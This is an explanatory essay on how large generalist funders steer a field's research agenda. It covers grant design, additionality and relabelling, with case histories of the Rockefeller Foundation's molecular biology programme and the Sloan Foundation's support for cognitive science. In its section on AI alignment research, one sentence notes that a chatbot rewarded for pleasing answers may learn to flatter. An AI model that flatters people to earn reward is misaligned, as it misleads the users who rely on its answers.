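# What happens to a research agenda when large generalist funders arrive

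## What a funder can change in a field of research

Governments, foundations and companies fund most academic research, largely through grants. Researchers apply, the funder's staff and outside reviewers judge the applications, and the winners receive a fixed sum for a fixed number of years. A project grant pays for one specified piece of research. In an open competition applicants propose their own questions, while in a targeted call the funder names the topic. The employee who designs a funding programme and chooses or recommends its grants is usually called a programme officer.

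Funders have some say over a field's research agenda, meaning which problems its researchers think are worth solving and which methods they accept. Small fields have the most to gain or lose. Often a few people start a field and donors who share their aims support it, until a large foundation, government agency or company with many other interests begins to fund it. Molecular biology, cognitive science, behavioral economics and nanotechnology all received such funding while they were young. AI alignment research is now receiving much larger sums than before.

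### Generalist funders and committed donors

A generalist funder is a foundation, government or company that funds many fields and entered the one in question for reasons other than a prior commitment to its founders' aims. One example is the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, which Mancuso and Broström (2023) describe in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*. It supports natural science, engineering and medicine to promote Sweden's long-term competitiveness. It spends about $63 million a year and issues two or three targeted calls annually, on subjects that change each time. One call was for software-intensive systems, which the foundation could fund without any prior attachment to software.

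Committed donors give to a field because they already accept its central concern. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund of this type, whose main purpose is to reduce the risk of global catastrophe through grants for AI safety and governance.

The line between generalist and committed donors blurs because a donor may support many causes and still share one field's central concern. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until that November, mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It works on more than a dozen causes, including lead poisoning, farm animals and housing, but it is also a committed donor to AI safety. It has backed the field since 2015 and holds that advances in AI could bring unprecedented risks. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its commitments to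 technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field came to $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026.

The label "generalist" describes a relation between one funder and one field, and that relation can change. For example, a programme officer hired by a generalist to look after a field may come to share its founders' worries. The label matters in practice because a generalist has to weigh the field against cancer research or better batteries, and wants reasons that make sense to people who do not already believe in the field.

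### Four routes from money to research

A hypothetical laboratory has six biologists. Four study how soil bacteria pass genes to one another, and two study whether genes for antibiotic resistance spread in the same way. A foundation opens a programme on antibiotic resistance and gives the laboratory £900,000 over three years. The foundation's grant list shows only the laboratory's name, the sum and the title "Spread of resistance genes among bacteria". That entry could describe any of the following cases.

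- The two resistance researchers hire technicians and run their usual experiments on ten farms instead of two. The money has chosen which existing researchers grow. A rival group that tracks resistance through hospital records, and did not get a grant, stays small.
- The four soil researchers put their project away and move to resistance. The money has induced a switch of topic, and the world has more resistance research and less soil microbiology.
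- The laboratory takes on a hospital physician and two doctoral students, none of whom has worked on bacteria before. The money has drawn in newcomers. The physician wants to know about wards, not farms, and the students may still be working on resistance thirty years later.
- The four soil researchers carry on exactly as before, but their reports now describe gene transfer as "a pathway for resistance". This is relabelling: describing existing work in a funder's vocabulary without changing the work.

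Anyone adding up grants would record £900,000 of resistance research in each of the four cases. Real laboratories mix the routes, and the evidence on each is uneven.

Early funding tends to lead to more funding. In *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*, Williams reports on a study of applicants for one early-career award. Those who scored just below the funding line won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it. The two groups' scores differed little, so merit is a poor explanation for the gap. Part of the gap arose because those who missed out applied for less money afterwards. A funder's early decision can therefore determine whose approach a field hears about ten years later, even if nobody's views change.

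The terms of a grant also affect who applies. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant of random size and length would alter their research strategy. Realistic changes to these terms, of 15 to 30 per cent, moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. They concluded that grant design matters more for who seeks the money than for what recipients do with it. However, the professors were stating their intentions, and they may behave differently with a real grant.

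A researcher who changes topics gives up time, skill and perhaps equipment, and economists have used American medical grants to estimate this switching cost. Researchers do still move. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience, and found that those with grants on topics the funder had chosen shifted their interests more than comparable scientists who had proposed their own. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that moves away from familiar areas could make research less influential, which would favour funding people who already work on the topic. That approach suits an established topic better than a new one, which hardly anyone works on yet.

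Newcomers are harder to study, because a comparison needs people who might have entered the field but did not. Their training still matters. Mancuso and Broström relay a worry that doctoral students funded entirely by a supervisor's project grants may work on projects so tightly specified that they never learn to choose a problem. A funder could bring many people into a field this way and still leave it short of people who can set its direction.

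There is better evidence for relabelling, though most of it comes from episodes in which researchers were avoiding trouble rather than chasing money. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 researchers with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research funder. Critics in Congress and a lobbying group had singled out their grants in 2003, mostly for work on sexual behaviour and drug use. The NIH withdrew none of the grants, but 51% of the researchers said that, because of the controversy, they removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of later applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% reframed their studies, and 17% dropped studies or did not renew them, for the same reason.

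It can be impossible to tell from documents whether researchers have changed their work or only how they describe it. In 2025 the NIH told its staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from awards that did not support such activities. The agency also uses software to sort awards into spending categories based on their text. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed continuing projects in the category for racial and ethnic minority health. Among projects whose summary stayed the same, 99.4% kept the category. Among those whose summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population, 15.7% kept it, although they were still funded. Reviewers then compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped such a name and judged that the stated aims had changed in 49. They could not tell from the summaries whether the scientists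 had changed their work in the lab.

*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines how economists' papers changed after news outlets reported in early 2025 on a list of words that US agencies were flagging in grant documents. Compared with papers from other American universities, papers from universities that rely more on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. About half of that fall came from papers whose main research question concerned one of those subjects, so economists seem to have changed some of their questions as well as their vocabulary. The fall extended to papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that a funder's preferences may influence researchers it does not pay.

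### Legibility and epistemic norms

Legibility is how easily an outsider can see what a problem is and whether a piece of work has made progress on it. Lead poisoning is legible because a blood test can measure it. Coefficient Giving reports that blood lead levels in Bangladesh fell by roughly 30% after the authorities acted against lead in turmeric. The same organisation also tries to lower the chance of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, where there is nothing comparable to measure, so its staff rely more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparisons between grants.

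An illegible problem may be just as important as a legible one, and a specialist may be able to tell when somebody has made progress on it. But a funder must decide before the research exists. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that competitive funding therefore drifts towards "research that can be credibly promised". In its account, applicants learn which proposals succeed and write more of them, so the drift doesn't require officials to reject risky work outright or anyone to act in bad faith. The essay is based on one practitioner's observation rather than a measurement.

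Epistemic norms are a field's shared standards for what counts as evidence, as a result and as good work. In mathematics, for example, the norm is proof, so if a computer confirms a conjecture in its first billion cases, mathematicians have encouraging evidence but no theorem. Suppose a funder asked every grantee for a measurable advance each year. Checking another billion cases would satisfy the funder, while searching for a proof might show nothing for a decade. If enough of the field depended on that money, young mathematicians could come to regard checking cases as the real work.

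Funders usually change a field's norms indirectly, by choosing the reviewers, asking for a particular kind of evidence, or sometimes bringing in people from a discipline with other standards. The effect can also be conservative. Heinze (2008) argues that funding that relies heavily on peer review tends to overfund mainstream research, because novel ideas often meet resistance from the community that must validate them.

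### Additionality

Additionality is the research that exists because of a grant and would not have been done without it. If the invented laboratory would have run its ten-farm study on a government grant anyway, the foundation's £900,000 added no farms, however good the results. (It may have freed the government's money for something else, which is an effect too, but one that is very hard to trace.)

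The success of grantees is, by itself, weak evidence of a funder's influence, because funders try to pick people who are going to succeed. A foundation that chose well but had no influence would still have an impressive list of prizewinners. Learning more requires looking at the people the funder turned down, and the records on them are usually thin. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that research on grant review typically has scores for every application but outcomes only for the funded ones. Historical cases have the same weakness. Warren Weaver, an officer of the Rockefeller Foundation, put the name "molecular biology" into print in 1938, and historians still dispute how much credit he and the foundation deserve for the field, as CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* notes.

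The Swedish foundation opened its files on 21 targeted calls between 2011 and 2018, which drew 1,234 applications and had 152 winners. This allowed Mancuso and Broström to match applicants with similar Swedish scientists who had not applied. They used software to score how closely each scientist's publications resembled the text of the call, from five years before it to five years after. Applicants moved towards the call's topic by about 0.12 of a standard deviation more than non-applicants, a modest difference.

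The rejected applicants moved almost as far as the winners, by 0.116 of a standard deviation, and the difference between the two groups was not significant. The winners' movement alone is therefore not enough to show that the grants had an effect. The published version of the study, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026), reports the same pattern.

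There are two possible explanations. Writing an application may give people ideas and collaborators that they keep after a rejection, in which case the call for applications changed the direction of research and the grants had no further effect on it. Or the applicants may already have been heading in that direction before the call. The paper does not claim to have separated these explanations. It also measures only the topic of research, not whether the winners did better or more ambitious work.

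Fields also change without funders steering them, so a fair test has to allow for that. In *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, Brady, Traag and colleagues are comparing over 10,000 grants from targeted programmes in several countries with over 80,000 from programmes that left the topic open. Their initial results suggest that what researchers publish closely matches targeted funding.

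### AI alignment research and the questions to ask

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. Systems can fail to do this because developers train them instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can reward the wrong thing. A chatbot rewarded for pleasing answers, for example, may learn to flatter. Some researchers test existing models for such failures and can report how often they occur. Others work on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what goals, beliefs and choice are in an idealised agent, where a good year's work may produce a better definition but no measurements. A generalist funder could assess tests for flattery far more easily than work on agent foundations.

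The first question about alignment, as about the older fields, is whether researchers, a programme officer or a review panel chose the problems. A targeted call for proposals does not show that the funder chose them if the people who later won the money helped to write it. The second question is what counted as progress, and whether specialists and the funder would have agreed on it.

Grant lists show fairly well who gained from a funder's arrival. It is harder to tell who was left out, because people who leave a field or never enter it produce few records. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* reports that university biomedical researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt as money gathered around specialties that interested private funders, though some felt it much more than others. A second funder can relieve this pressure, but Gläser and Velarde warn that extra sources often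 come with conditions of their own, so having several funders does not guarantee independence.

After the money stops, a field may keep its new people, journals and standards of evidence, or it may return to its earlier work. Madsen and Nielsen followed British scientists and found that grant recipients tended to drift back towards their original interests once the grant expired, whether the funder or the recipients had chosen the topic.

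## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology, 1928–1951

The Rockefeller Foundation began in 1913 with money from the Standard Oil fortune and spent its early years mainly on public health and medicine. By 1930 it also had divisions for the natural sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. In 1933 it decided to centre its work in natural science on one idea, that scientists should study living things with the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the resulting programme from 1933 to 1951. Warren Weaver ran it, and admirers of the foundation often credit the programme with creating molecular biology.

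### From buildings to research projects

In the 1920s the Rockefeller charities supported science mostly by giving universities large sums for buildings and endowments. Kohler, in *The Management of Science* (1976), traces this habit to the trustees, conservative men of affairs who feared the public would accuse them of dictating to scientists. A university with a capital grant could choose its own research. One of the charities, the International Education Board, granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, and only 1.6% went directly to research. Another, the General Education Board, gave 98% of its $12.2 million for American science to nine institutions.

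American universities then grew so much, partly thanks to these gifts, that Rockefeller money no longer made much difference to them. By the mid-1920s eight private universities had endowments of between $20 million and $69 million (Kohler, *A Policy for the Advancement of Science*, 1978). Raymond Fosdick, a trustee and John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s chief counsel, wrote in 1927 that the charities' sums were now "relatively insignificant", though they could still improve the quality of higher education. In 1928 he reorganised the charities around a single foundation. It put research ahead of teaching and practical application, supported individuals instead of institutions, and paid for specific projects agreed with the scientist in advance.

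Fosdick's plan did not settle which sciences to favour, and the natural science division lacked a clear direction for four years. An earlier programme in human biology, which had covered heredity and race, ended with the reorganisation. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took over the division in 1930, wanted to fund the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in August 1931. If he had stayed, the foundation might have spent the 1930s funding research on photosynthesis and forests. After he left, Max Mason, the foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, recruited Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin. Kohler concludes that the choice of field was largely a historical accident.

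Weaver chaired a mathematics department and had trained in classical physics. He had once thought quantum mechanics would not last, but by 1932 it was well established, and he had come to believe that the long-term future of physical science lay in its application to biology. He had never done a biological experiment, which he called "a real handicap" in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report, 1958*. Kohler thinks it also helped him, because a biologist might have tried to strengthen particular disciplines, while Weaver looked for large problems that anyone with a useful technique could work on.

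In his retrospect in the 1958 report, Weaver explained his reasoning by sorting scientific problems by how many things vary at once. Before 1900 physicists mostly dealt with two quantities, such as the pressure and volume of a gas. Later they learned to deal with billions, provided these varied in a disorderly way. It is impractical to follow fifteen colliding balls on a billiard table, but with millions of balls the averages become predictable. Living things fall in between, with a moderate number of factors that all depend on one another, which Weaver called "organized complexity". A watchmaker can take out a spring and study it separately, but a physiologist who removes a heart from a live animal can learn only a limited amount from it.

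He also thought that physicists would go on making progress whether or not the foundation gave them extra money, and that the foundation could therefore do more by helping people apply the tools of physics to biology. The division had roughly $2 million a year for science throughout the world, which was too little to support every field.

### "Psychobiology" as a shelter

Weaver's first detailed plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered most of natural science. Its main sections were the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes" (what goes on in living things); the same three sciences applied to the earth and atmosphere; genetics; and quantitative psychology. Smaller sections dealt with the structure of matter, physical chemistry, and probability and statistics. Mason struck out psychology and all the smaller sections. He kept earth science but made clear that he considered it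 marginal, and no project would qualify simply because it was interesting in itself. The trustees dropped earth science in 1934, which left a program devoted almost entirely to vital processes, originally one part of a broad plan.

These cuts removed the fields Weaver knew best and left him covering nearly the same fields as Alan Gregg, who ran the medical division and was building a programme in psychiatry and brain research. In December 1933 the two men presented their work to the trustees as a single unit covering psychiatry, hormones, vitamins, the biology of sex, embryology, genetics and biochemistry. They divided it by how ready each science was for use, with Weaver taking those that needed more basic work before doctors or psychiatrists could apply them.

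In Kohler's account, the word "psychobiology" helped protect this arrangement within the foundation. The Depression had made many people suspicious of physical science, which they blamed for unemployment, and some talked of a moratorium on research. Ernest Hopkins, a Rockefeller trustee, thought the foundation was investing in a remote future that civilisation might not last long enough to reach, and he wanted to redirect much of the money to the study of crime. Psychiatry was easy to defend to such a trustee. Under the joint heading, Weaver could present the chemistry of cells as groundwork for understanding the mind. Kohler doubts that a programme in the physical sciences as such would have survived in 1933 or 1934.

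To make the case, Weaver called for a "new science of Man" in his progress report of February 1934. He asked whether genetics could become sound enough for people to "hope to breed, in the future, superior men", and whether physiologists could learn enough about sex to bring it "under rational control". He also asked whether research on glands would lead to treatments for mental and physical disorders, and whether knowledge of vital processes would make it possible to "rationalize human behavior".

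Other American philanthropies of the time had similar aims. Kay, in *Molecules, Cells, and Life*, notes that the Carnegie philanthropies and another Rockefeller body, the Bureau of Social Hygiene, supported eugenics as well as genetics. Historians differ on how much weight to give Weaver's words. Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision Of Life*, argues that leading scientists and their sponsors deliberately directed biology towards a shared vision of science and society, so she treats the social aims as central. Kohler is more interested in how the words helped Weaver inside the foundation. The genetics that Weaver funded had little to do with human breeding. It included experiments by George Beadle, Boris Ephrussi and Alfred Kühn on the substances that control eye colour in insects. These grants do not show what he hoped the research would lead to.

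Here the programme officer, rather than the scientists, did the relabelling. Weaver described basic research to his trustees in terms of its eventual use. The label still had some effect on funding, since he did support work on hormones, nutrition and sex. When Fosdick moved those subjects to Gregg's division in 1937, Weaver was rather relieved, and within a week of the trustees' approval he was pressing for organic and physical chemistry to replace them.

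### The project grant

Weaver had planned to combine fellowships, large grants to departments, and small grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows in their first jobs. The financial crisis of 1933–34 forced him to suspend the departmental grants and the small ones. That left the project grant, a medium-sized award that the officers had regarded as a provisional compromise between large and small grants. It paid a scientist or a group about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. Typically, a physicist or chemist joined a biologist to apply a physical technique to a biological problem.

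By the end of 1934 Weaver had selected 39 projects. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology (the study of hormones) and nutrition, and six in genetics. Thirty-one were in the United States. One grant paid Harold Urey and a group of biologists and biochemists at Columbia University to use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, in biological experiments. In Copenhagen Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh received money to use radioactive isotopes in physiology. In Sweden The Svedberg received a grant to adapt the ultracentrifuge, which spins solutions fast enough to separate large molecules, for biochemistry.

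The project grant suited nearly everyone in the foundation. It was big enough that the trustees did not complain of scattering money and small enough not to look extravagant. The universities paid the overheads. A grant was about $20,000 over three years, so the $6 million that the International Education Board had given the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for the 200-inch telescope would have paid for nearly 300 of them.

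The project grant also gave Weaver much more control than a capital grant. He could judge each project by how well it fitted his programme, and according to Kohler he could often discreetly influence its design. Because the typical grant required collaboration, it favoured scientists willing to work across disciplines. At first Weaver relied on outside committees to tell him who was good. As he grew more confident, he looked for applicants himself, which meant keeping up with people in eight disciplines.

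Applicants had reason to promise quick results. In January 1934, Weaver wrote in his diary that Elmer Miller, a researcher at the University of Chicago, had claimed his group could "clean up the vitamin work" in one year with Rockefeller support.

According to Weaver's review for the Rockefeller Foundation, his programme, which came to include agriculture, spent 62.5% of its money between 1932 and 1959 on research in universities and other laboratories, and less than 8% on buildings and endowments. In the 1920s the proportions were nearly reversed.

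### The appraisal of 1934

When the trustees approved the programme in December 1933, they also set up a committee under Fosdick to decide whether the foundation needed a new course. They were worried about money because the yield on the foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59% of book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933. Fosdick's committee asked several scientists, led by Simon Flexner, for their opinion of Weaver's plans. Flexner directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, a separate organisation whose department heads chose their own problems. Fosdick may have picked him because he was known to be unsympathetic.

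Flexner argued that a plan of this kind would shut out some areas of research and tempt scientists into others for grants rather than out of interest. He also disputed that the plan was new, because biologists already used physical and chemical methods as general tools. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should have so much power over biology and medicine. When Fosdick asked whether he would have supported the programme as a trustee, Flexner replied that he would have approved parts of it, but that he could point to projects in which scientists seemed to have designed the work less because it was feasible than "because it fitted into the foundation scheme".

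Flexner complained specifically about the quality of proposals. Comparing the projects Weaver funded with the same scientists' work under other funding could have tested this complaint, but Fosdick's committee did not make the comparison.

Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, objected to planning in general and asked for more "scientific opportunism". He warned that when outsiders set the problems, research turned into a "competitive struggle for tangible results" and began to resemble business. William Howell, an emeritus professor of physiology at Johns Hopkins, also feared for the independence of science, but he did not want the foundation simply to follow scientific fashion. He favored setting some long-range goals and endowing a few strong institutions to pursue them.

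Fosdick wrote privately that he had got "very little" from the scientists' reports, and that the quarrel over planned research was an old one, which in his view the foundation had settled in 1928. Yet in his own report he conceded much of what Flexner feared. If a foundation announced an interest in astronomy or anthropology, he wrote, many institutions would "develop a zeal" for it, and the trustees might choose badly even with good intentions. His remedy was for the officers to use good judgement and stay vigilant, and he proposed no outside check on them.

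He paid more attention to David Edsall, a trustee and the dean of Harvard Medical School, who supported Weaver but found his claims too optimistic. Edsall saw no dependable evidence that large spending would bring quick results. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and thought it might become profoundly important "in the course of a few decades"; James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA nineteen years later.

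The cuts that followed the appraisal gave Weaver more say over how to spend his budget, although it could not grow. The foundation abolished "fluid" research grants, which universities could spend as they liked, and ended all grants to institutions it considered scientifically backward. It reduced fellowships in areas unrelated to its special programmes, including some in mathematics and physical science. The trustees told the officers to use grants for individual projects connected with those programmes as much as possible, and urged Weaver to replace the name "vital processes" with "experimental biology".

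### Which work grew

Weaver described his choices in the language of investment. He wanted fields that had already had some success and had obvious room for more. A field should not be so poor that it would take years of spending to produce any results, or so well funded that more money would add little. Biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics met this test. They had established departments, recruits and techniques, and Kohler observes that applying a new physical instrument to an old problem in such a field was almost certain to produce something new. This made the programme very easy for trustees to follow, because they could see that Svedberg's ultracentrifuge could measure things nobody had measured before, even if they did not understand proteins.

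Other fields did less well by the same test. Weaver judged that experimental embryology would need more time before chemists and X-ray specialists could do much for it, and was content for it to stay small. He thought mammalian genetics promising but expensive. In nutrition he paid only for the biochemistry of vitamins, because government agencies and drug companies already supported nutrition research well. Although Weaver was a physicist, he did not try to build up biophysics, which in 1938 he called "an orphan subject" with too few permanent jobs to attract able young people. Doing so would have required professorships, laboratories and systematic training, which the foundation was unwilling to fund. Its officers wanted to change how biologists worked, and they did so through existing disciplines.

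Most recipients of the foundation's biochemistry funding came from other fields: they were physical and organic chemists, physicists, physiologists, mathematicians and biologists. Kohler describes the older leaders of American biochemistry as "conspicuously absent". By the late 1930s, a new generation had emerged who could use isotopes and ultracentrifuges and knew both organic chemistry and physiology. Many of them came from Rockefeller projects.

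At least one biologist said that his standards had changed. From 1934 the foundation supported a partnership in the Netherlands between the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver. Wilbur Tisdale, a foundation officer in Paris, reported in 1935 that the biologists had at first been confused in Ornstein's laboratory and the physicists had been confused by the biology. Kluyver told Tisdale that he had thought he knew something about experimental accuracy until he saw Ornstein continually checking the intensity of his light sources and watching for variations in conditions that a biologist would ordinarily assume to be constant.

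Weaver admitted in his 1958 review that the emphasis on measurement had a drawback. He wrote that his background had almost surely made him too enthusiastic about research that yields to precise measurement, and that he found it hard to get excited about systematics, the work of describing and classifying species. Physical precision did not guarantee success either. The programme supported research on "mitogenetic radiation", a supposed ultraviolet glow from dividing cells. Numerous investigators looked for it, some with sensitive instruments, but scientists had given up the idea by the end of the 1930s.

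Weaver's own verdict on the first years was mixed. In a report of May 1936, he wrote that a considerable part of the money had "added to the quantity of research in the chosen fields" without significantly changing its nature or quality. He claimed a deeper influence in a smaller number of cases, where scientists had taken up research they would not otherwise have done, though he thought this influence was still more potential than actual. His examples included the chemist Linus Pauling at Caltech, the X-ray specialist William Astbury at Leeds, the organic chemist Robert Robinson, and the Copenhagen group around Bohr. Because Weaver had every reason to present his programme well, his admission that much of the money had changed little deserves more trust than his list of successes.

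After the Second World War the American government began to spend heavily on biology through several agencies, and industry joined in. Weaver himself planned the foundation's exit and turned its attention to agriculture. From about 1951 the foundation cut its project grants in the United States. It instead offered some of its best scientists five to seven years of money that they could spend on anything within their general programme, at whatever pace they chose. An internal memorandum of 1953 recommended such grants because they did not tie a scientist to "some unhappy promise" to solve a practical problem. The foundation had abolished flexible money for universities in 1934 and used project grants to steer research, but once other funders were paying for projects, it judged that the best researchers most needed flexible money.

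### Did the foundation create molecular biology?

The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". The most striking evidence for such claims is that 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology between 1954 and 1965 went to people the foundation had supported. On average, its support had begun more than nineteen years before the prize.

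The long gap between grant and prize means the foundation could not have been backing people who were already famous for the prizewinning work. Weaver remarked in 1958 that if titles were the test of a good grant, an almanac and a bright secretarial staff could replace foundation officers. But the gap does not show that the money made the difference, since Weaver may simply have been good at spotting talent. Some of his choices were easy to spot, since Bohr, Krogh and Svedberg had all won Nobel Prizes before he became an officer.

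The list also looks less remarkable given the foundation's size. Large private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States before the war. About 1,400 people held Rockefeller fellowships in natural science and agriculture between 1932 and 1958, and others received research grants. If most leading biologists of that generation took some Rockefeller money, then most laureates would have too. The count would be more informative alongside the share of equally able biologists who received grants and never won anything. Weaver recognized this problem. He called each grant "an experiment without a control" and pointed out that the foundation had often paid only a small part of a scientist's costs.

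Biology was probably already moving in this direction. Kohler shows that Weaver's idea was commonplace by 1932. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan and his school expected the next great advance to be a chemical understanding of the gene, and chemists had spent the 1920s promoting biology as a field full of opportunities. Kay describes biophysics as "in the air" by the late 1920s. The Rockefeller Institute opened a biophysics subdivision in 1927, and in 1928 Caltech, the University of Pennsylvania and the laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor on Long Island set up their own departments or institutes. Most of these scientists could probably have continued their work without Weaver, though perhaps more slowly and with worse equipment.

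Thorfin Hogness, a physical chemist at Chicago, shows how hard it is to separate a grant's effect from a change already under way. In 1928 he was publishing on the ionisation of iodine and in 1932 on the gas cyanogen. By 1940 his group was publishing on the molecules that cells use in respiration. Weaver named him in 1936 as part of the evidence for the programme's deeper influence. However, the foundation approved the Chicago grant only in February 1934. By then Hogness and two colleagues had already written up a method for measuring faint light, and one of the colleagues was using it to study chlorophyll. The grant may have enlarged a change that had begun without it. (Economists' estimates of switching costs draw on thousands of grants, whereas a single career offers nothing to compare it with.)

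The answer also depends on what "molecular biology" means. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out the historian Pnina Abir-Am's 1982 challenge to the usual story. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation had accelerated the study of life at the level of molecules and had been one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960. But she argued that its contribution to the rise of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s was more apparent than real. In her view, the foundation's policy was to move techniques from physics into biology through well-chosen scientists who were also good administrators. She called this the "colonisation" of biology by physics.

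Four historians replied to Abir-Am in 1984. Robert Olby defended the importance of Weaver's support for Astbury and Pauling, and Ditta Bartels asked whether the policy should count as a success or a failure. John Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques and also defined which problems molecular biologists would study. Edward Yoxen was sceptical that the transfer of techniques had been central. He had argued elsewhere that the foundation organised its grants around fundamental problems partly to change what counted as an explanation in biology. If Yoxen was right, Weaver mainly influenced the field's epistemic norms. Abir-Am answered that her critics had too readily assumed that the foundation's philosophical leanings determined its spending.

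Kluyver's experience fits neither side perfectly. He adopted a physicist's standards of measurement, as Yoxen's argument would suggest, but he remained an equal partner with his own biological questions, so "colonisation" does not describe his case well.

In a history of Caltech, Kay gives the foundation a larger role and argues that molecular biology did not develop at random. Scientists and sponsors at Caltech were in close contact. In 1945 Pauling and Beadle sent the foundation a $6 million, fifteen-year plan for research on the central problems of biology. The plan gave a leading place to proteins, which Weaver believed were involved in nearly all vital processes. The scientists and the foundation influenced each other, because the scientists proposed the agenda but knew the foundation's preferences well.

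García Deister uses one of molecular biology's best-known results to test whether the foundation and its advisers had identified the important problems in advance. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how the bacterium *E. coli* switches on the genes it needs to digest the sugar lactose. One gene carries the instructions for a protein that attaches to the DNA and blocks a neighbouring group of genes. Lactose disables this protein, allowing the cell to read the genes. Jacob and Monod called such a group of genes an operon. Later accounts often describe the control of genes as one of biology's fundamental problems and the operon as its solution.

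If the foundation had steered biology by choosing problems, someone should have listed gene control beforehand, but Pauling did not include it among the great problems he set out in 1945. In the 1950s Jacob was working in the institute's attic on viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod was studying how bacteria make enzymes, later on the ground floor. They used different species, and they began to treat gene control as a problem of its own only when they noticed that their results looked alike. Rockefeller money did reach them, mainly as equipment after Monod became head of a department in 1954. García Deister concludes that what mattered was the movement of techniques and people, and that the idea of a field organised around problems known in advance comes from later storytelling. This is only one case, but it counts against the strongest version of the foundation's claim,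 because the operon, Jacob and Monod's model of gene control, belongs to the discipline the foundation supposedly created.

Early funding also had more leverage because techniques were scarce. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, explains that in the 1930s and 1940s only a few laboratories could build and run the new instruments. Scientists had to travel to those laboratories, often on Rockefeller fellowships. The Nazis also drove many scientists out of Europe, and several founders of molecular biology were refugees or emigrants. The foundation helped resettle some of these refugees, but it had not planned this source of talent. By about 1960 European governments were building molecular biology institutes, so the field's survival after Weaver left depended a great deal on other funders.

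The discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 drew on several lines of Rockefeller-supported research. Watson and Crick relied on X-ray data from King's College London, where the foundation supported John Randall's group, and on ideas about helical molecules that went back to Pauling and Astbury, whom it had supported since the 1930s. Weaver and most of his grantees had not expected DNA to be the key to heredity. Kay writes that most biochemists of the 1930s looked to proteins to explain heredity, and that only a few researchers studied the biological role of DNA and related molecules. But the X-ray methods the foundation paid for also worked on DNA.

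## The Sloan Foundation and cognitive science from the 1970s

Cognitive science is the study of how people, other animals and machines perceive, remember, reason and use language, and it draws on psychology, linguistics, computer science and several other disciplines. In the late 1970s the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York charity that funds many areas of science, began a special programme for the field. Sloan paid for research centres, conferences and other things that hold a new discipline together, whereas Weaver had worked through existing ones. Many of the field's institutions survive, but its researchers still disagree about whether they share a research agenda and whether they need one.

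### Work and money before Sloan

Psychologists were relabelling their work for one another long before the Sloan Foundation took an interest. In the first half of the twentieth century, most experimental psychologists in the United States became behaviourists. They held that psychology should study only observable behaviour, and they distrusted theories about the mind. George Miller, who trained at Harvard in the early 1940s, learned to translate his ideas about speech and hearing into behaviourist jargon. Miller (2003) recalls in *The cognitive revolution* that a scientist's reputation could depend on doing this well.

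Miller traces cognitive science to 11 September 1956, the second day of a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that could prove theorems in logic. Noam Chomsky argued for describing a language by the rules that generate its sentences, and Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. He says he left convinced, more by intuition than by reason, that all this work belonged to a larger whole.

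Other funders supported this work early on. In 1958 the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which promotes research across the social sciences, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, held a three-week course on simulating thought by computer. The Ford Foundation was among the patrons. For the SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compared what the 20 participants and seven staff published before and after the course. Nearly half of them noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, for example, had worked on the statistics of learning, and by 1961 he was running a project that led to computer simulations of presidential elections. Heyck concedes that some of them would probably have moved in this direction anyway, since they were interested enough to apply. (The Swedish study of targeted calls ran into the same difficulty.)

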